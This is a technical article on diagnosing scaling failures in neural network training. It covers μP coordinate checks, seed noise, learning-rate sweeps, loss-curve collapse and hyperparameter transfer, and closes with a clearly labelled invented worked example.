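Wider μP models normally have lower training loss throughout a run. *Tensor Programs V* recommends checking for this pattern early in training, which takes little compute, to find mistakes in a μP implementation. The check is less informative under SP, where the pattern can hold at small widths and fail at larger ones.

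Curves that cross don't always indicate a fault. In the paper's widest μP test, the ordering broke down briefly around 100 million tokens, probably because of noise. Strong weight decay can also slow a model early in a run and help it later, as Kim and colleagues found.

A coordinate check measures how much the activations change over the first few training steps. Engineers train the same network at several widths and record a layer's activations before training (x₀) and after t steps (xₜ). They plot the typical size of the entries of xₜ − x₀ against width on log-log axes. A flat line means the activations change by the same amount at every width. If the change instead rises from 0.1 at width 256 to 0.4 at width 4,096, it grows fourfold while the width grows sixteenfold, so the slope is 0.5. At that slope, the change would be about 1.6 at width 65,536.

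*Tensor Programs V* proposed this check for finding errors in μP code, where every line should be flat. SP with a fixed learning rate normally fails it, because the logits change more in wider networks. A failure shows which layers may limit the learning rate. The final loss may still be good, since cross-entropy tolerates some growth in the logits. Even when a network passes, the check covers only the first training steps, and the alignment between updates and activations can change soon afterwards.

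A more direct approach is to reproduce the failure in a small model. Wortsman and colleagues did this by raising the learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* instead uses μP in reverse, to convert a large model's settings into equivalent settings for a narrow one. Suppose an SP model of width 8,192 fails at a learning rate η with Adam. A model of width 256 is 32 times narrower, so the conversion raises its hidden and output learning rates to 32η and leaves the embedding rate at η. The initial output weights become √32, or about 5.7, times their usual size. (The attention scale also changes if the queries and keys are shorter in the narrow model.)

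The paper tested the conversion on two-layer SP transformers. Loss curves plotted against learning rate had the same shape for wide models and for narrow models with converted settings, and both became unstable at the same learning rates. The wide models still reached lower losses because they had more capacity to fit the data.

The method also helped explain two failures in larger models:

- A transformer of width 8,192 diverged partway through training. A model of width 256 with converted settings diverged too, and its activations showed that the attention logits had grown out of control. The team later confirmed the same cause in the wide model.
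- A language model with 6 billion parameters repeatedly became unstable in the middle of training. The team reproduced the problem with 100 million parameters and solved it by retuning the small model with a random search.

### Seeds and sweeps

A random seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the data. If the final loss varies between seeds with standard deviation s, and each of two sizes trains with k seeds, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of

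s·√(2/k)

With s = 0.01, the standard error is 0.014 for one seed per size, 0.008 for three and 0.005 for eight. Halving it takes four times as many runs. The noise also has to be measured at the learning rate being tested, because results vary far more near the point where training becomes unstable. *Tensor Programs V* notes that training loss can depend less on the seed than validation loss does, and much less than translation scores do.

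An unsuitable learning rate may give the same poor loss with every seed, so running more seeds cannot reveal the problem. Finding it requires a sweep of learning rates at each model size. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tested, the sweep has to continue in that direction until the loss rises again. Lingle's first sweep of the widest SP model stopped before that point.

The outcome of a search also depends on luck. *Tensor Programs V* repeated a random search 25 times on a translation model with 40 million parameters. Each search tried five combinations of settings directly on the model. A quarter of the searches scored 33.62 or less on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best scored 35.45. For a model with 211 million parameters, each search tried three combinations, and training diverged in two of the three searches. The same model reached 26.40 with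 the default settings of a standard software library, so the failed searches did not show a limit of scale.

Picking the best of several noisy runs also makes a model look better than it is. If five settings are equally good and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.01, the lowest of the five losses will on average be about 0.012 below the true value. A larger model with five runs could therefore appear to beat an equally good smaller model with one. Both sizes need the same number of runs, and the winning settings should ideally be rerun with new seeds.

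### When loss curves coincide

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that a whole loss curve can reveal poor scaling that the final loss does not. They rescale each curve so that models of different sizes can share one plot. The horizontal axis is x, the fraction of the run completed, and the vertical axis is

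ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

where L(x) is the loss at that point, L(1) is the final loss and L₀ is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Suppose L₀ is 1.80 and a small model has a loss of 2.50 halfway through training and 2.30 at the end. Its rescaled loss at the halfway point is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4. If a larger model is going to finish at 2.10, its loss halfway through should be 1.80 + 1.4 × 0.30 = 2.22.

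When the rescaled curves of all sizes coincide, the researchers say that they collapse. The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues explains why this can happen. It adds a size term and a data term to L₀. If every model trains on the best amount of data for its size, the data term ends up as the same multiple r of the size term at every size. At an earlier point x, the size term is the same but the data term is larger by a factor of x^−β, where β is the data exponent. The rescaled loss is then

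ℓ(x) = (1 + r·x^−β) / (1 + r)

Model size no longer appears in the formula, so with the corrected exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, r is about 0.95 and ℓ is about 1.14 halfway through training for models of any size. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate after warmup, but Qiu and colleagues also use a theory of gradient noise to explain why the curves still collapse when the rate falls.

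They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on chess games and on sequences made from small images, using μP and five seeds. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled loss curves differed between sizes by about as much as unrescaled curves differ between seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes became smaller than the seed noise, in some cases for the last half of the run. A run with an unusually low loss late in training tends to finish with a low loss, so dividing the curve by its final value cancels much of the random variation between seeds. One run per size may therefore be enough to detect a difference that would otherwise take many seeds.

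To see what breaks the collapse, Qiu and colleagues trained seven-layer perceptrons with widths from 384 to 2,048 on an artificial regression task. Under μP the curves coincided. With one learning rate for all widths the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly the same as under μP. In the chess models, increasing the data too quickly with model size also separated the curves. A deviation therefore shows that something scales badly, but not which setting is responsible.

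### A fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, whose width, depth, batch size and weight decay all changed with size. The curves coincided when every model had the same learning-rate schedule shape, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same τ, the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages past updates. The Llama 2 models' curves do not coincide because the models differ in tokens per parameter and in τ, so the mismatch alone is not evidence that the larger models trained badly.

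The final loss is unknown while a model is training, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the value that best aligns the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training, then watch for later deviations.

Comparison with a 500-million-parameter model exposed a fault in the training of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 234 tokens per parameter. The larger model's ordinary loss curve rose visibly only after 90% of training, but the comparison showed that the problem had begun near 60%, when the team restarted the job on a different allocation of hardware. Tests with different batch sizes traced the fault to a numerical error in the loss code, which occurred only when the hardware processed batches in pieces of certain sizes. The team fixed the code and restarted from before the deviation, and the run then followed the expected curve closely. Without the comparison,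 they might have blamed the data near the end of the run or concluded that the larger model had stopped improving.

Some deviations from the shared curve are not faults of this kind. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training losses fell below the curve late in training, but their losses on held-out text stayed in line with projections. At 20 tokens per parameter, small differences appeared early because warmup took up a different share of each run.

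The same comparison can reduce the compute needed for sweeps. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model partway at each setting and used the expected curve to predict its final loss. In sweeps of weight decay, this method found a nearly optimal value after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the run with the lowest current loss failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, because the loss curves of runs with different τ can cross later in training.

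However, models' curves can still collapse onto one another when the models share the same poor tuning. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, scaled the learning rate and weight decay as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, and tried several starting values for both. The curves coincided for both good and bad starting values, though most closely for the best ones. Collapse therefore shows that the settings change consistently with size, but a sweep is still needed to show that they are good.

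The curves of very small models may also fail to collapse for reasons unrelated to tuning. Bu and colleagues recommend using at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or at least 1 billion at 100. They also exclude the first part of training, which makes the curves match more closely.

As a large-scale test, they predicted the loss curve of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token. They based the prediction on much smaller models, the large model's first three available checkpoints, and Microsoft's own formula for final loss. The predictions for the later checkpoints were off by 0.34% on average and by at most 0.68%. Engineers can compare a forecast like this with the loss curve of a run that is too expensive to repeat.

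### Three measures of hyperparameter transfer

Sweeps at several widths also show how safely engineers can copy a learning rate to a larger model. The three measures that Kalra and Barkeshli used to compare SP with μP summarize this:

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | E = average of (L − L̂)² | How far the measured losses L are from the fitted losses L̂ |
| Loss gap at infinite width | R = L*(∞) − L*best(∞) | How far the recipe's best loss would end up above that of the best recipe tested |
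| Robustness exponent | κ = α − 2β + γ | Whether copying a learning rate becomes more or less costly, compared with the remaining gain from width |

The fitted exponents α, β and γ describe how the best loss, the best learning rate and the penalty for missing that rate change with width.

For example, take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. If β = 0.5, κ is −0.3, and each fourfold increase in width reduces the relative penalty for copying the learning rate by about a third. If the best learning rate settles more slowly, with β = 0.1, κ is 0.5 and the same increase doubles the relative penalty.

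The three measures indicate different problems. A large prediction error, SP's main weakness, means that small models are a poor guide to the best learning rate for a large one. A positive κ means that engineers should retune at the larger size instead of copying the small model's rate. A large gap R means that the recipe performs poorly even with a well-chosen rate. This comes closest to a real limit of scale, but it is a limit of the recipe, since another recipe does better at the same widths.

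These measures describe only the region around the best learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli excluded every run whose loss was more than 1.35 times the best at its width, which left out most runs that diverged. A recipe could therefore score well on all three measures and still fail badly at a learning rate copied from a much smaller model.

### Are small models harder to tune?

In a 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues found that too little tuning can hide a scaling law entirely. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters on randomly chosen combinations of settings, fitted a curve to the best results, and tested it on models with up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate it reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and its predictions became accurate only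 with 256. An irregular trend from a few attempts per size is therefore weak evidence of a real limit.

Tuning became easier as models and their training data grew together. The share of combinations of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. With four random attempts, the chance of finding at least one is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. Giving both models the same small number of attempts would therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of size.

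Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions matter when adjusting the settings near the optimum. This number, q, fell towards one as models grew. The expected error after M random attempts shrinks as M^(−2/q), so quadrupling the attempts halves the error when q is 4 and divides it by 16 when q is 1.

Extensive searches are practical at small sizes because each run takes little compute. When data grows in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. But even a good search does not make forecasts for much larger models reliable. Separate fits, each based on 128 runs per size, agreed near the measured sizes but gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. A fitted curve that levels off far beyond the tested sizes is therefore poor evidence of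 a limit.

A larger model could have more good settings and also lose more performance with bad ones, so these results don't necessarily conflict with reports that larger models are more fragile. *Tensor Programs V* describes large transformers as "famously fickle to train", and Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate rose with size. They measured sensitivity by averaging the extra loss over a range that included extremely high learning rates, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted how many combinations of settings came close to the best loss.

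Good settings can also change with width. In Lingle's SP grid, the learning rates that came within 0.1 of the best loss at width 128 did not overlap with those at width 2,048. A rate copied from the smaller width would therefore fail at the larger one, even if a search there could easily find a good rate.

In the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, sensitivity fell sharply only when models and data were both large. Adding parameters with little data made tuning only slightly easier, so the result may not apply when a wider model trains on the same small dataset. Their threshold of 0.1 bits per character is also fairly loose. If a token averages four characters, it equals about 0.28 nats per token, which is larger than many of the differences between recipes.

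Architecture can also change the result. Tuning became only slightly easier with size in transformers that normalize activations after each residual addition instead of before each layer. Lourie and colleagues say the effect of size might also differ under μP.

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a language model of width 512 and another of width 2,048 on the same fresh data, with the same number of steps. Both use a learning rate of 10⁻³, which worked best for the smaller model. The larger model's final loss is 3.010 and the smaller one's is 3.000. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

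The loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, so one run of each size cannot show whether the larger model is worse. The team trains each model with eight seeds, and the averages are again 3.010 and 3.000. The standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/8) = 0.005, so the gap is two standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 15 such experiments. The larger model is probably worse at this learning rate, but the rate may not suit it.

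The team then sweeps the learning rate at both widths. They first try 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³. The larger model does best at the lowest rate tested, so they add two lower rates for both models:

| Learning rate | Width 512 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.101 | 2.861 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.049 | **2.842** |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.014 | 2.893 |
| 10⁻³ | **3.000** | 3.010 |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 3.012 | 3.264 |

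With a retuned learning rate, the larger model is ahead by 0.158. This gap is far larger than seed noise or picking the best of five runs could explain, so the failure was due to tuning. The learning rate sweep also took fewer runs than training eight seeds at each size, so the team could have saved compute by doing the sweep first.

If the larger model had instead done best at 10⁻³, with higher losses at learning rates above and below it, the learning rate would not explain the gap. The team would then need to test per-layer learning rates, warmup, weight decay and batch size, and repeat the comparison with more seeds. If the larger model still did worse, they could report that they had found no training recipe that made the extra width useful on this data.
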